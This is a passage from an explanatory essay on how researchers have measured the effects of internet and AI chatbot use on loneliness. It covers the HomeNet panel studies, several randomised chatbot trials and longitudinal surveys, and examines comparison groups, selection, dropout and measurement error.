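| Positive mood | 0.14 | 0.1% |
| Stress | 0.01 | 5% |
| Computer skill | 0.31 | 0.1% |
| Knowledge of the Pittsburgh area | −0.03 | 5% |
| Wanting to stay in the Pittsburgh area | −0.13 | 5% |

The team tested about two dozen outcomes, so about one should have reached the 5% significance level by chance. Nine did, and most of those results are favourable. The two social circle results are the reverse of those from 1998.

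The smallest coefficients, 0.01 for stress and −0.03 for local knowledge, cannot be in SD units, because in a sample of this size a coefficient on that scale would have to be about 0.07 to 0.09 to be significant at the 5% level. They may be misprints or in other units. Either way, they are not good evidence that the rise in stress was tiny compared with the rise in positive mood.

In the second study, stress and positive mood were the only measures of psychological wellbeing that changed with internet use across the whole sample, and both went up. People who used the internet more also reported larger social circles, but on average they were not detectably less lonely or less depressed. The effect on loneliness depended on the person. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier.

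The team also asked what people gave up to go online. Over the year, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television, and the decline was almost entirely among adults. Kraut had left open in 1998 whether an hour online was worse than the hour of television it might replace. If these adults gave up television to go online, they may have lost little time with other people.

### Which objections the new work met

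The second study answered the complaint about measures fairly well. It kept the earlier scales and added others, including self-esteem, trust and closeness to specific friends and relatives. It also tested whether the effects differed by age. Teenagers who used the internet more gained comparatively more support and family conversation, though these results were only marginally significant. Adults gained more face-to-face contact and felt closer to distant friends and relatives.

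In the second study, the team also asked people how often they went online for information, for contact with friends and family, to meet new people and for entertainment. Adding these four uses to the models made no significant difference to the overall effects. But people who did a lot of one tended to do a lot of the others. For example, use for information and use for contact with friends and family correlated at 0.65, which would have made their effects hard to separate in a sample of a few hundred.

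The second sample was no more random than the first. The first study recruited families from journalism classes and community boards, while the second recruited newspaper readers with a new television or computer. Everyone in both studies lived around Pittsburgh. The second sample had smaller shares of teenagers, minority households and computer novices, and Kiesler and colleagues warn that such differences rule out a direct comparison of the two studies.

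The researchers made no progress on Hoffman's main objection, largely through no fault of their own. They had designed a randomised comparison, but changes in the market undid it. The favourable coefficients from 1998–99 therefore need the same caution as the unfavourable ones from 1995–97. A man might join a choir in the spring of 1998, make a dozen friends, feel happier, and start checking email every night because the choir arranges its rehearsals that way. The regression would link his greater internet use to a larger social circle and a better mood, even though the choir caused all three. In the same way, it would have made chat rooms look harmful if a teenager used them because he was already lonely.

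The revision showed that the 1998 result was not general. If heavier internet use made people lonelier as a rule, the association should have continued among the same families after May 1997 and appeared in the sample of computer and television buyers, but neither happened. Either finding is enough to withdraw a general claim about what the internet does to people, even without a control group. The findings do not show that early heavy use was harmless for the HomeNet families, and they are weak evidence that the internet then began to benefit people.

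### Whether the reversal lasted

Later studies did not all reproduce the favourable result. HomeNetToo, the closest in design to the original, found no positive or negative effect. The project gave free computers, internet service and technical support to 117 adults in a low-income community in the American Midwest, and automatically recorded their internet use for 16 months. Two thirds of the participants were African American, 80% were women and almost half had a family income below $15,000 a year.

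The participants spent an average of 43 minutes a day online, and a quarter spent more than two hours. None of the four measures of internet use predicted any of the six measures of wellbeing or the ten measures of social involvement. In the depression model, for instance, people with more daily hassles were more depressed and extraverts were less depressed, while time online made no detectable difference.

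The researchers attributed the result to how little these adults used the internet to communicate. They sent about three emails a week and almost never used chat rooms, probably because few of their friends and relatives were online. If so, HomeNetToo provides little evidence about people who go online mainly to talk to someone, the use that had made the 1998 finding a paradox.

*Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* concludes that worries about a negative social impact are "unwarranted", which is too confident for a study of this size. In a simple test with 117 people, a true association of 0.15 would reach significance only a little more than a third of the time. Repeated measurements may have improved those odds, but the null result is still compatible with an effect as large as the one reported in 1998. The wellbeing measures the article describes also do not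 include a loneliness scale.

After the favourable results of 1998–99, a larger study by Kraut and other colleagues reproduced part of the original negative finding. Starting in late 2000, they surveyed 922 people three times over a year, recruiting them by dialling random telephone numbers across the United States. Kraut and Burke report that people who used the internet more overall became more depressed. The association was marginal after six months but significant over the full year. Hoffman had wanted a random sample, and in this one the effect on depression was in the same direction as in the first HomeNet study.

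Looking at each type of use separately helped explain this. Depression rose among people who went online more to meet new people or to spend time in groups of mostly strangers, and it fell among people who went online more to talk to friends and family. Looking for information, shopping and entertainment made no clear difference. The overall effect in a sample could therefore be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on what people did online. Kraut and Burke also cite a one-year study of Dutch adolescents in which depression rose with web surfing and fell with chatting to friends, but only among those who got little support from their closest friends.

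Meanwhile, some social scientists were coming to believe that the internet's psychological benefits for teenagers might now outweigh its harms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Coming of Age on the Internet*. It describes a review of a decade of research, written by the psychologists Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter.

Social networking sites gave researchers much better records of what people did online. In a study that Kraut and Burke describe, 1,927 Facebook users took three surveys a month apart, and the researchers matched their answers to server logs. Users who received more personal messages and comments from close friends became less lonely and less depressed, and felt more supported. Messages from acquaintances, reading other people's updates and posting to a wide audience did not bring these improvements.

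About 60 extra comments from close friends were associated with a rise in perceived support similar to the one people report after a death in the family, when friends gather round. But friends also write more to someone who has started making more effort with them, and that effort could raise the person's sense of support even without Facebook. The researchers adjusted for major events such as bereavement or losing a job, which removes some explanations of this kind, but they could not adjust for changes that no survey question covered.

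Kraut and Burke argue, as the team did in 1998, that panel studies guard against reverse causation. But they acknowledge that the analyses are still correlational, since a move, a lost job or a serious illness during the study could change both how people use the internet and how they feel. That is more cautious than the team's wording in 1998.

They are more critical of one-off surveys, and give an example from their own work. In data that the team collected with the Pew Internet and American Life Project, people who communicated online with a particular person also tended to phone and see that person more. This was probably because people contact those they are close to in every way available, rather than because online contact supports in-person friendship. When the team followed the same people over time, greater internet use predicted a decline in visits to that person.

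Kraut and Burke regard randomised experiments as stronger evidence, but doubt that anyone could run one on the long-term effects of internet use. Once nearly everybody is online, few people will agree to let chance decide whether they go without the internet for a year. A deactivation experiment avoids the problem of 1998 by paying randomly chosen users to stop for a time. But it has to be short, and it measures the effect of temporarily losing a technology that people have built into their lives, which can differ from the effect of first taking it up.

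## Comparison groups: what a chatbot is being compared with

Kraut and Burke doubted that anyone could run a year-long experiment on internet use, but several teams have since run shorter ones on chatbots. They randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot, or to stop, usually for two to four weeks. Loneliness rose in one trial, fell in another and did not change in a third. These results seem to conflict partly because the trials compared chatbots with different things.

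Suppose a student who has just moved to a new city talks to Replika for ten minutes every evening. The table gives invented scores, on the 20 to 80 scale, for how lonely she would be after a month of this or of each of three alternatives.

| How she spends the ten minutes | Her loneliness after a month |
|---|---|
| Talking to Replika | 44 |
| Whatever she would normally do | 46 |
| Word puzzles | 44 |
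| Texting a classmate | 41 |

Replika leaves the student 2 points less lonely than her normal evenings would, no less lonely than word puzzles would, and 3 points lonelier than texting a classmate would.

The most useful comparison depends on what someone needs to know. A university choosing between a chatbot and a scheme that pairs up new students needs to know how chatting with a bot compares with chatting with a classmate. That comparison is little use to a housebound man with nobody to text, whose realistic alternative may be television. A psychologist who wants to know whether the conversation itself has an effect, beyond that of a pleasant daily routine, needs a comparison with another daily activity, such as puzzles.

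If the student already used ChatGPT every day, her normal evenings would include a chatbot, so researchers could only change how she used it or take it away.

### A trial in which everyone had a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger early trials, had no group without a chatbot. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It enrolled 2,539 people and analysed the 981 who finished.

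The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people could choose any topic, some received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and others received a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Every week participants filled in an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, scored from 1 to 4.

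Average loneliness fell by 0.02 points a week, or about 0.08 points (0.10 SD) over four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season, rather than ChatGPT, could have caused the fall. The fall was about as large as the effect Zhao and colleagues later found in their deactivation experiment, so ignoring background changes of this size could hide a real effect or create a false one.

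Reports of benefit from smaller programmes have the same problem. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

The MIT and OpenAI trial could test whether one version of ChatGPT leaves people lonelier than another. The team reported that people in both voice groups ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, and that personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones. These differences are tiny, at about 0.05 standard deviations or less, and the evidence for them is weak.

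These results come from an ordinary regression, which assumes that every observation is independent. The published table lists 981 observations, but its other statistics match a model fitted to 4,905, which is 981 people times five surveys. If the analysis counted each person five times, it overstated how certain the results were. The team also fitted a mixed-effects model, which accounts for similarities between one person's answers from week to week. In that model, neither the version of ChatGPT nor the type of conversation made a significant difference to loneliness.

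Both models also adjusted for the time people spent chatting, which depended partly on the version they were given. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so someone who typed for ten minutes a day was more unusual within their group than someone who talked for that long. Comparing people who spent equal time chatting can therefore undo some of the balance between the groups that randomisation created.

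The trial's other main result was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, and these associations held in the mixed-effects model too. But the researchers set only a minimum of five minutes a day, and participants chose how much longer to chat. Their averages ranged from about 1 minute a day to almost 28. As in HomeNet, something like a breakup during the study could have raised both a person's use and their loneliness. To test whether longer chats make people lonelier, researchers would have to assign the time, for instance five minutes a day to one group and twenty to another.

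The team randomised some things, but its finding about heavy use rests on the same kind of evidence as HomeNet's. In both studies, average loneliness fell, while heavier users finished lonelier than lighter ones.

| | HomeNet, 1998 article | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 169 | 981 |
| Length | One to two years | Four weeks |
| Change in average loneliness | Fell by 0.14 SD | Fell by about 0.10 SD |
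| Loneliness of people whose use was one SD higher | 0.15 SD higher | About 0.04 SD higher |
| Group without the technology | None | None |

The association with heavy use was less than a third as large in the chatbot trial. That could be because four weeks is short, or because a few extra minutes a day is not much.

### Carrying on as usual

A French trial did include a comparison group that carried on as usual. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked the other group of adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Osmonbekov gives the total as 12,365 people, about half in each group.

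The people who talked to AI became lonelier relative to the comparison group. They were also less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family in person. They still rated the conversations as pleasant. Holidays and the season cannot explain the differences between the groups, because they affected both.

This does not contradict the fall in loneliness that Fang and colleagues observed, because their participants might have improved even more without ChatGPT.

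The French result is good evidence about what happens when researchers ask people to confide in a chatbot every day, but it is less clear which part of the request caused the harm. Talking about your private life for a month may draw your attention to what is wrong with it, whoever or whatever you talk to. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. Keeping a diary could do that too, so researchers would need a comparison group that kept diaries to tell whether the chatbot made the effect worse.

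Scott Rosenberg's complaint about HomeNet also applies to this trial, since these French adults confided in AI because the researchers asked them to. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's registration, calls the request a nudge. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she can't sleep may get more from it than someone who uses one as a daily task for a study.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a six-week trial with a similar comparison, in which college students with a wellness-oriented chatbot became less lonely than students with no intervention and felt more connected to their university. The students and the product were different from those in France, and either could explain the opposite result. But students given a wellness app may also expect to feel better, unlike students given nothing. Comparing a chatbot with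 nothing therefore mixes the effect of the conversations with the effects of having a daily task, getting attention from researchers and hoping the chatbot will work.

What counts as usual use also changes over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people used a chatbot socially and emotionally every day, while 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. People in the comparison group could therefore use chatbots too. As more people choose to confide in AI, the two groups in such a trial will become more alike. HomeNet's second experiment failed in a similar way, because most of the comparison households went online.

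### Another way to pass ten minutes

Guingrich and Graziano dealt with the problem of the daily task in their own trial by giving one to both groups. They recruited 183 people online and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The games were the *New York Times* Mini Crossword, Wordle and Connections. Both groups typed words alone on a device, and both apps offered something new each day and prompted people to subscribe.

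Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and one of the researchers checked them all. Both groups did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The 155 people who completed the study, 78 using Replika and 77 playing the games, filled in the twenty-item UCLA Loneliness Scale four times.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness at any point. They also did not differ on a questionnaire about the quality of their social lives, or in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

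So the trial did not detect any difference between Replika and word games. Replika may still have had an effect, because the games may have had one too. Someone who compares Wordle scores with her sister every morning may be less lonely for it. If both activities helped a little, or both took a little time away from friends, the groups would look the same. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed an effect as small as 0.10 SD.

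The one difference between the groups was that, after one week and again after two, people with Replika expressed more desire for company, support or someone to talk to. They averaged about 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, against just under 1.5 for the word-game players. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Perhaps talking to Replika reminded people that they would like to talk to someone, or perhaps the word games distracted players from that wish. A group with neither Replika nor word games would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The researchers compared the groups on several measures at several times, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance.

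Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern inside the Replika group. People who wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, for instance as having feelings or consciousness. Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported a larger effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better.

The word-game players answered the same questions about whether the games had feelings and consciousness, and those who gave higher ratings again reported a bigger effect on their relationships, with a correlation of 0.33. Seeing a word game as conscious is unlikely to improve anyone's friendships, so some people probably just give higher ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about. This may account for part of the correlation in the Replika group as well. The desire for company predicted how humanlike Replika seemed, but not how humanlike the games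 seemed. However, nobody randomly assigned people to see Replika as humanlike, and seeing it that way did not predict their scores for social health.

How habit-forming a chatbot looks also depends on what it is compared with. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who responded had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. Guingrich and Graziano therefore found no sign that Replika was more habit-forming than word games. In another trial, students who had used a chatbot were more likely to continue than those who had kept a journal, but less likely than those who had texted each other.

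### A person

That other trial, by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and three colleagues, is the clearest comparison between a chatbot and a person. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), it involved 296 university students in their first semester, when many people lose touch with old friends before making new ones. Every day for two weeks, students in one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, those in another chatted with a bot called Sam, and those in a third wrote one sentence in a journal.

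The researchers ran the chatbot, Sam, on a small OpenAI model. To give it a fair chance, they instructed it to listen actively, show empathy and be a supportive friend. Students sent roughly as many messages to Sam as to a human partner, and Sam's replies contained more empathy than the human partners' replies.

Loneliness fell by around 9% among the students who texted each other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by around 2% both among those who talked to the chatbot, Sam, and among those who wrote in a journal.

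The benefit of a human partner over a journal is therefore 7 percentage points, not the full 9%. If these students had started at 40 on the twenty-item scale, with the usual standard deviation for students of about 10.8 points, the gap would be about 2.8 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The real gap may have been smaller, since Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with.

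The students who used Sam were no lonelier than those who wrote a sentence a day in a journal, and UBC notes that the study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. If the trial had compared Sam only with human partners, a reader might have concluded that they do. The study also doesn't show that Sam was useless, because the trial had no group without a task. New students might have become lonelier as the semester went on, and Sam and the journal could both have prevented some of that.

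Having a human partner differed from texting Sam in several ways. The pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, which nobody could do with Sam. They were at the same university and might run into each other again. Petrova reports that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also suggest a study group or introduce other people, and students showed much more empathy towards each other than towards Sam. Li's explanation is that people need to give support as well as receive it. The trial can't separate the benefit of giving support from that of meeting in person or the prospect of a new friend. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, and that if it didn't, it would be a worse friend than many commercial companions.

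*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reported earlier experiments comparing a companion chatbot with several alternatives. According to De Freitas's later summary, talking to the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or doing nothing.

Differences in when loneliness was measured could explain much of the disagreement. Those experiments measured how lonely people felt around the time of a conversation. In a week-long study, talking to the chatbot relieved loneliness each day, but the relief did not build up from one session to the next. Li's team gave the loneliness questionnaire before the two weeks and again on day 15. The students also reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but this did not make them less lonely by the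 end of the two weeks.

The human comparison was also different. A chatbot can match a stranger who is pleasant company for a few minutes in a single online conversation and still fall well short of a classmate who texts every day for two weeks and may become a friend.

In the Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but should not replace proper meals. The trial supports the advice not to replace human contact with chatbots, at least for students. It did not test whether chatbots help people who have no classmate or anyone else to text, because most of its participants were not short of company. UBC reports that Dunn thinks chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people such as the elderly.

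### Users who gave up AI for two weeks

All the trials so far asked people to use a chatbot in a way researchers chose. Zhao and colleagues instead started with people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and took it away. They compared going without ChatGPT with these users' normal use, which was mostly practical. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected.

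Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and randomised 625 of them in the spring and summer of 2026. They asked 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT history, which would show any messages sent from a phone.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). Two weeks after the trial ended, the 14-day group was 0.16 SD less lonely (p = 0.016). The team found no significant effect on emotional state at either point, or on broader wellbeing. People in the 14-day group also reported more social support and more in-person contact.

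An estimate of 0.10 with p = 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimate. That is about 0.1 to 2 points on the 20 to 80 scale, again using the student spread. The follow-up interval is wider, at about 0.03 to 0.30, so it would be wrong to conclude that the benefit grew after people went back to AI.

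Because the result is so close to the threshold, the details of the analysis matter. The team had preregistered its plan, publishing it in advance so that it could not pick whichever analysis gave the best result. It planned to compare the groups' loneliness at the end of the two weeks, adjusting for their loneliness at the start. For the main result, it instead used a model that included the surveys in between, which is a sensible way to get a more precise estimate, and added demographic variables. The team reports that an analysis closer to the original plan gave an effect of similar size in the same direction, and that leaving out the demographic variables did not change the results.

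The plan also listed loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses, so the team followed common practice and did not correct the p-values for testing both. A strict correction would double 0.028 to 0.056, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. The finding may still be right, but it is less secure than "significant" suggests, and another trial could easily fail to reproduce it.

Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone paid to go two weeks without ChatGPT may guess that the researchers expect an improvement. The researchers asked the comparison group to stop for a day partly to reduce this problem, so that everyone could feel they had taken part in the experiment. But two weeks is a much bigger undertaking than one day. The 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others, which is enough to pay for an evening out with friends.

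The null result for emotional state is some reassurance, because people who were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or who were pleased about the money, would probably have reported better moods as well. But a participant who guessed that the study was about social life might have adjusted only their answers about it.

A larger share of the one-day group, which had less money at stake, also dropped out. In that group, 74.3% completed the final survey, compared with 85.9% of the 14-day group. This difference would exaggerate the benefit of stopping if the people who left the one-day group were those whose loneliness had fallen most. That is possible, since someone whose social life has just improved may not bother with another survey.

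A rough calculation shows how large the bias could be. If the one-day group had kept as many people as the 14-day group, about 14% of those who remained would have been people who in fact dropped out:

$$\frac{85.9 - 74.3}{85.9} \approx 0.14$$

Their absence could create a false difference of 0.10 SD only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 SD (0.10 ÷ 0.14) more than that of the people who stayed, which is a very large difference for two weeks. Uneven dropout on this scale could plausibly have added to the effect but is unlikely to have produced all of it. The calculation assumes that the remaining dropouts were similar in the two groups, which may not be true. For example, people who found life without AI miserable could have left the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues also weighted their data to allow for the dropout and got similar estimates.

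The follow-up result is based on 442 of the original 625 people. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, which could explain why they were still less lonely. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly.

One weakness may instead have reduced the measured effect. About 19% of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey had used AI at some point when they were supposed to abstain. Their lapses would make the two groups more alike, so the effect of giving up AI completely may be somewhat larger than 0.10 SD.

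The trial also provides little evidence about regular users who would refuse to go without AI for $40 a week, since everyone who joined had to accept that offer. A programmer who would lose half a day's work each week without ChatGPT would refuse, and so might someone who relied on it for comfort.

### What stopping can say about starting

The trial did not test whether taking up AI made regular users lonelier in the first place. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from the trial's result, even if two weeks without AI really does make them a little less lonely.

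Three levels of loneliness are involved. For someone who has used ChatGPT for two years, let $K$ be their loneliness if they keep using it, $S$ their loneliness if they stop for two weeks, and $N$ their loneliness if they had never started. The trial estimates the average of $K - S$. The effect of having taken up ChatGPT is $K - N$, and the two are related like this:

$$K - N = (K - S) + (S - N)$$

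The last term, $S - N$, is the effect of two years of use that remains after two weeks without ChatGPT. If it is zero, stopping exactly reverses the effect of starting. The trial cannot show whether it is zero, because everyone in it had already used ChatGPT.

A trial in which people stop using AI for two weeks could underestimate the harm from starting to use it. For example, a man who used to phone his brother whenever his car broke down might have asked ChatGPT instead for two years, and the brothers might have grown apart as a result. Two weeks without AI might get him to call once, but it would not restore the relationship.

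The trial could also make the effect of AI look worse than it is, because some benefits can last after people stop using AI. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with AI were more likely to go on to have it than those who used AI for something irrelevant. If a woman made up with her sister after practising this way, they would still be reconciled during her two weeks without ChatGPT, so the trial would miss that benefit.

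Giving up AI temporarily can also change behaviour in ways that never having used it would not. Before ChatGPT, people who wanted a recipe often used a search engine or a cookbook. Someone who has lost the habit of searching and gives up AI for two weeks may ask a friend instead. Two weeks is also short enough to treat as a challenge and talk about with others. Some of the extra company could therefore result from stopping, rather than from a return to how people lived before.

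Trials that get people to start have the opposite limitation. They show what happens in the first few weeks, often for a use that the researchers chose. In the French trial, starting daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier, and in the American one, stopping mostly practical use made people less lonely. Both results point towards harm and deserve to be taken seriously, but neither confirms the other because the two trials tested different uses. A closer check would randomise people who rarely use AI to start using an assistant for everyday tasks, and follow them for long enough to see whether they stop asking their friends for help.

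## Selection: who uses chatbots, how much, and who stays in the study

The randomised trials of chatbots have lasted only weeks. Evidence about longer periods comes from people who chose to use a chatbot, how much to use it, and whether to keep answering surveys. These choices can mislead researchers. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, rather than result from their use (reverse causation). A setback such as a divorce may increase both chatbot use and loneliness. People who fare badly may also be more likely to leave the study.

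Each problem needs its own remedy. Asking people about divorces, for instance, does not help if the newly divorced stop answering the surveys.

HomeNet gave internet access to families who had not sought it out, which made reverse causation less likely, and their initial loneliness did not predict how much they went online. Most chatbot researchers instead recruit people who already use the product.

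### Users who went looking for company

Some people say they started using a chatbot because they were lonely. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users gave this reason. One was a 22-year-old man who was alone in a hospital.

*Chatbot Companionship* (2024) surveyed people who already used companion chatbots and found that those with longer sessions were slightly lonelier. The correlation was 0.10, so session length accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness. Frequency of use was not significantly correlated with loneliness. Reverse causation could easily produce a link this weak, or hide a small benefit.

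Favourable surveys have the same weakness. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human connections. But older people who are healthy and curious enough to try a chatbot may also be more likely to join a dance class, which could explain why they are less lonely. The researchers acknowledge that a one-off survey of volunteers cannot support conclusions about benefit or harm.

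### Users who stayed with Replika

For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who were using Replika in late 2021. On a standard questionnaire, 90% counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. An earlier survey had found that 53% of students in the United States were lonely. In their written answers, 63.3% of the Replika users described at least one benefit, such as having a friend who was always available or coping better with stress. Thirty students, or 3%, said without being prompted that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

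The team emailed randomly chosen people from a list of Replika's users, but random sampling can only make a sample resemble the list it comes from. Students had to have used Replika for more than a month, so a student who found it creepy and deleted it after three days could not take part. Participants also had to be willing to spend 40 to 60 minutes on a survey for a $20 gift card.

Surveying only current users can greatly overstate how often a chatbot helps. Suppose 1,000 students try a companion chatbot and it helps 300 of them. Suppose also that a month later, 80% of the students it helped are still using it, but only 20% of the others are. That leaves 240 students it helped and 140 it did not, so a survey of current users would find that it had helped 240 out of 380, or 63%. Nobody could tell from that survey alone whether the chatbot helps 63% of the people who try it or 30%.

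The accounts of the 30 students may well be accurate, and a product that prevents even a few suicides matters a great deal. But the survey could not count students who turned to Replika in a crisis, got no help from it and left. The 90% figure also does not show that Replika made students lonely. Maples and colleagues say it is unclear whether loneliness first drew these students to the app.

Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz published a critical response in the same journal in November 2025. In *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, a notice from her research group, SOCKS, Zimmerman objects that the study took "Replika's narrative at face value". She and Ruiz also argued on the website The Luddite that many of the users may have been using Replika for its romantic or sexual features, and that the article had not made this clear. If so, the results may not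 apply to students who want help with their mental health and have no interest in an AI partner. Maples and colleagues published a reply. Their original article had already named selection bias as a reason to study the positive findings further before drawing conclusions.

### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026) tested directly for reverse causation in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveying more than 2,000 adults up to four times over 12 months. Half of the participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). At each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

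People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size.

The link between isolation and later chatbot use is good evidence that lonely people seek chatbots out. In the HomeNet research, by contrast, loneliness did not predict later internet use. Researchers who do not measure earlier loneliness should therefore expect chatbot users to be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

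The link from use to later isolation is harder to interpret. Folk and Dunn also measured how socially connected people felt, which is a broader and more stable measure. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Folk advised against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots.

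### Comparing people with themselves

Two common ways to study change in a panel deal with different confounders. The HomeNet team's lagged regression compared different people who started with similar scores. A within-person model compares each person with their own usual level.

Suppose Maria usually scores about 50 on the loneliness scale and talks to a chatbot for an hour a week. A lagged regression would compare Maria with other people who began at 50 but used chatbots less, and ask who was lonelier at the end. A within-person model would look for a period when Maria used the chatbot for three hours a week instead of the usual one, and ask whether Maria's next score was above 50. In a simple form, the model is

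$$L_{i,t+1} - \bar{L}_i = a\,(L_{i,t} - \bar{L}_i) + b\,(U_{i,t} - \bar{U}_i) + e_{i,t+1}$$

where $L_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s loneliness at survey $t$, $U_{i,t}$ is their chatbot use, and $\bar{L}_i$ and $\bar{U}_i$ are their usual levels of each. The coefficient $a$ allows for a bad spell that lasts from one survey to the next. The coefficient $b$ is positive if people tend to be lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. The term $e_{i,t+1}$ is everything else.

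If shyness adds 10 points to every score Maria gives, it also adds 10 points to her usual level, so it cancels out when researchers compare her scores with that level. They don't have to measure shyness or even think of it. The 1998 regression removed the effect of shyness only to the extent that the first loneliness score and the extraversion questionnaire captured it.

This protection also limits what a within-person model can detect. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every night, all year, never departs from their usual level, so their data don't help estimate $b$. If a steady habit slowly makes people lonelier, the model could miss it.

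The model also does not control for anything that changes during the study, which was a weakness of HomeNet and of Fang and colleagues' finding about heavy use. Folk and Dunn asked about several major life events, including moving house, starting a relationship, going through a breakup and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, which is some evidence against the most obvious confounder.

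But loneliness often has causes that don't appear on a list of major events. A man's closest friend might take a job with long hours and stop visiting. The man would have nothing to tick on the survey, but the loss of those visits might make him lonelier and also lead him to talk to a chatbot more often.

### A baseline measured with too few questions

Both kinds of model adjust for earlier loneliness, but the adjustment fully works only if the earlier score is accurate. Loneliness scores contain noise because people misread questions or answer after a bad night's sleep. If lonely people use chatbots more, this noise makes chatbot use appear to increase later loneliness even when it has no effect.

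For example, two people might both score 45 on the first survey, but only one goes on to use a chatbot heavily. Heavy users tend to be lonelier, so that person is more likely to be a lonelier person who answered on a good day, while the lighter user is more likely to be a contented person who answered on a bad day. The regression treats them as equally lonely. At the next survey, each tends to score closer to their true level, so the heavy user appears to have become lonelier than the lighter one.

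The size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose chatbots have no effect at all on loneliness, and that:

- people's true loneliness at the start has a correlation of 0.3 with their later chatbot use
- it has a correlation of 0.7 with their score on the later loneliness survey
- the first survey has a reliability of 0.54, which means that real differences between people account for 54% of the variation in scores, and random noise for the rest.

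Use and later loneliness are connected only through true loneliness at the start, so the correlation between them is the product of the two links:

$$r_{UY} = 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$$

The first survey's scores correlate with true loneliness at the square root of the reliability, $\sqrt{0.54} \approx 0.735$. The noise weakens the score's other correlations by the same factor:

$$r_{XU} = 0.735 \times 0.3 \approx 0.22 \qquad r_{XY} = 0.735 \times 0.7 \approx 0.51$$

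Here $X$ is the first score, $U$ is chatbot use and $Y$ is the later score. The standardised coefficient for use, holding the first score constant, is

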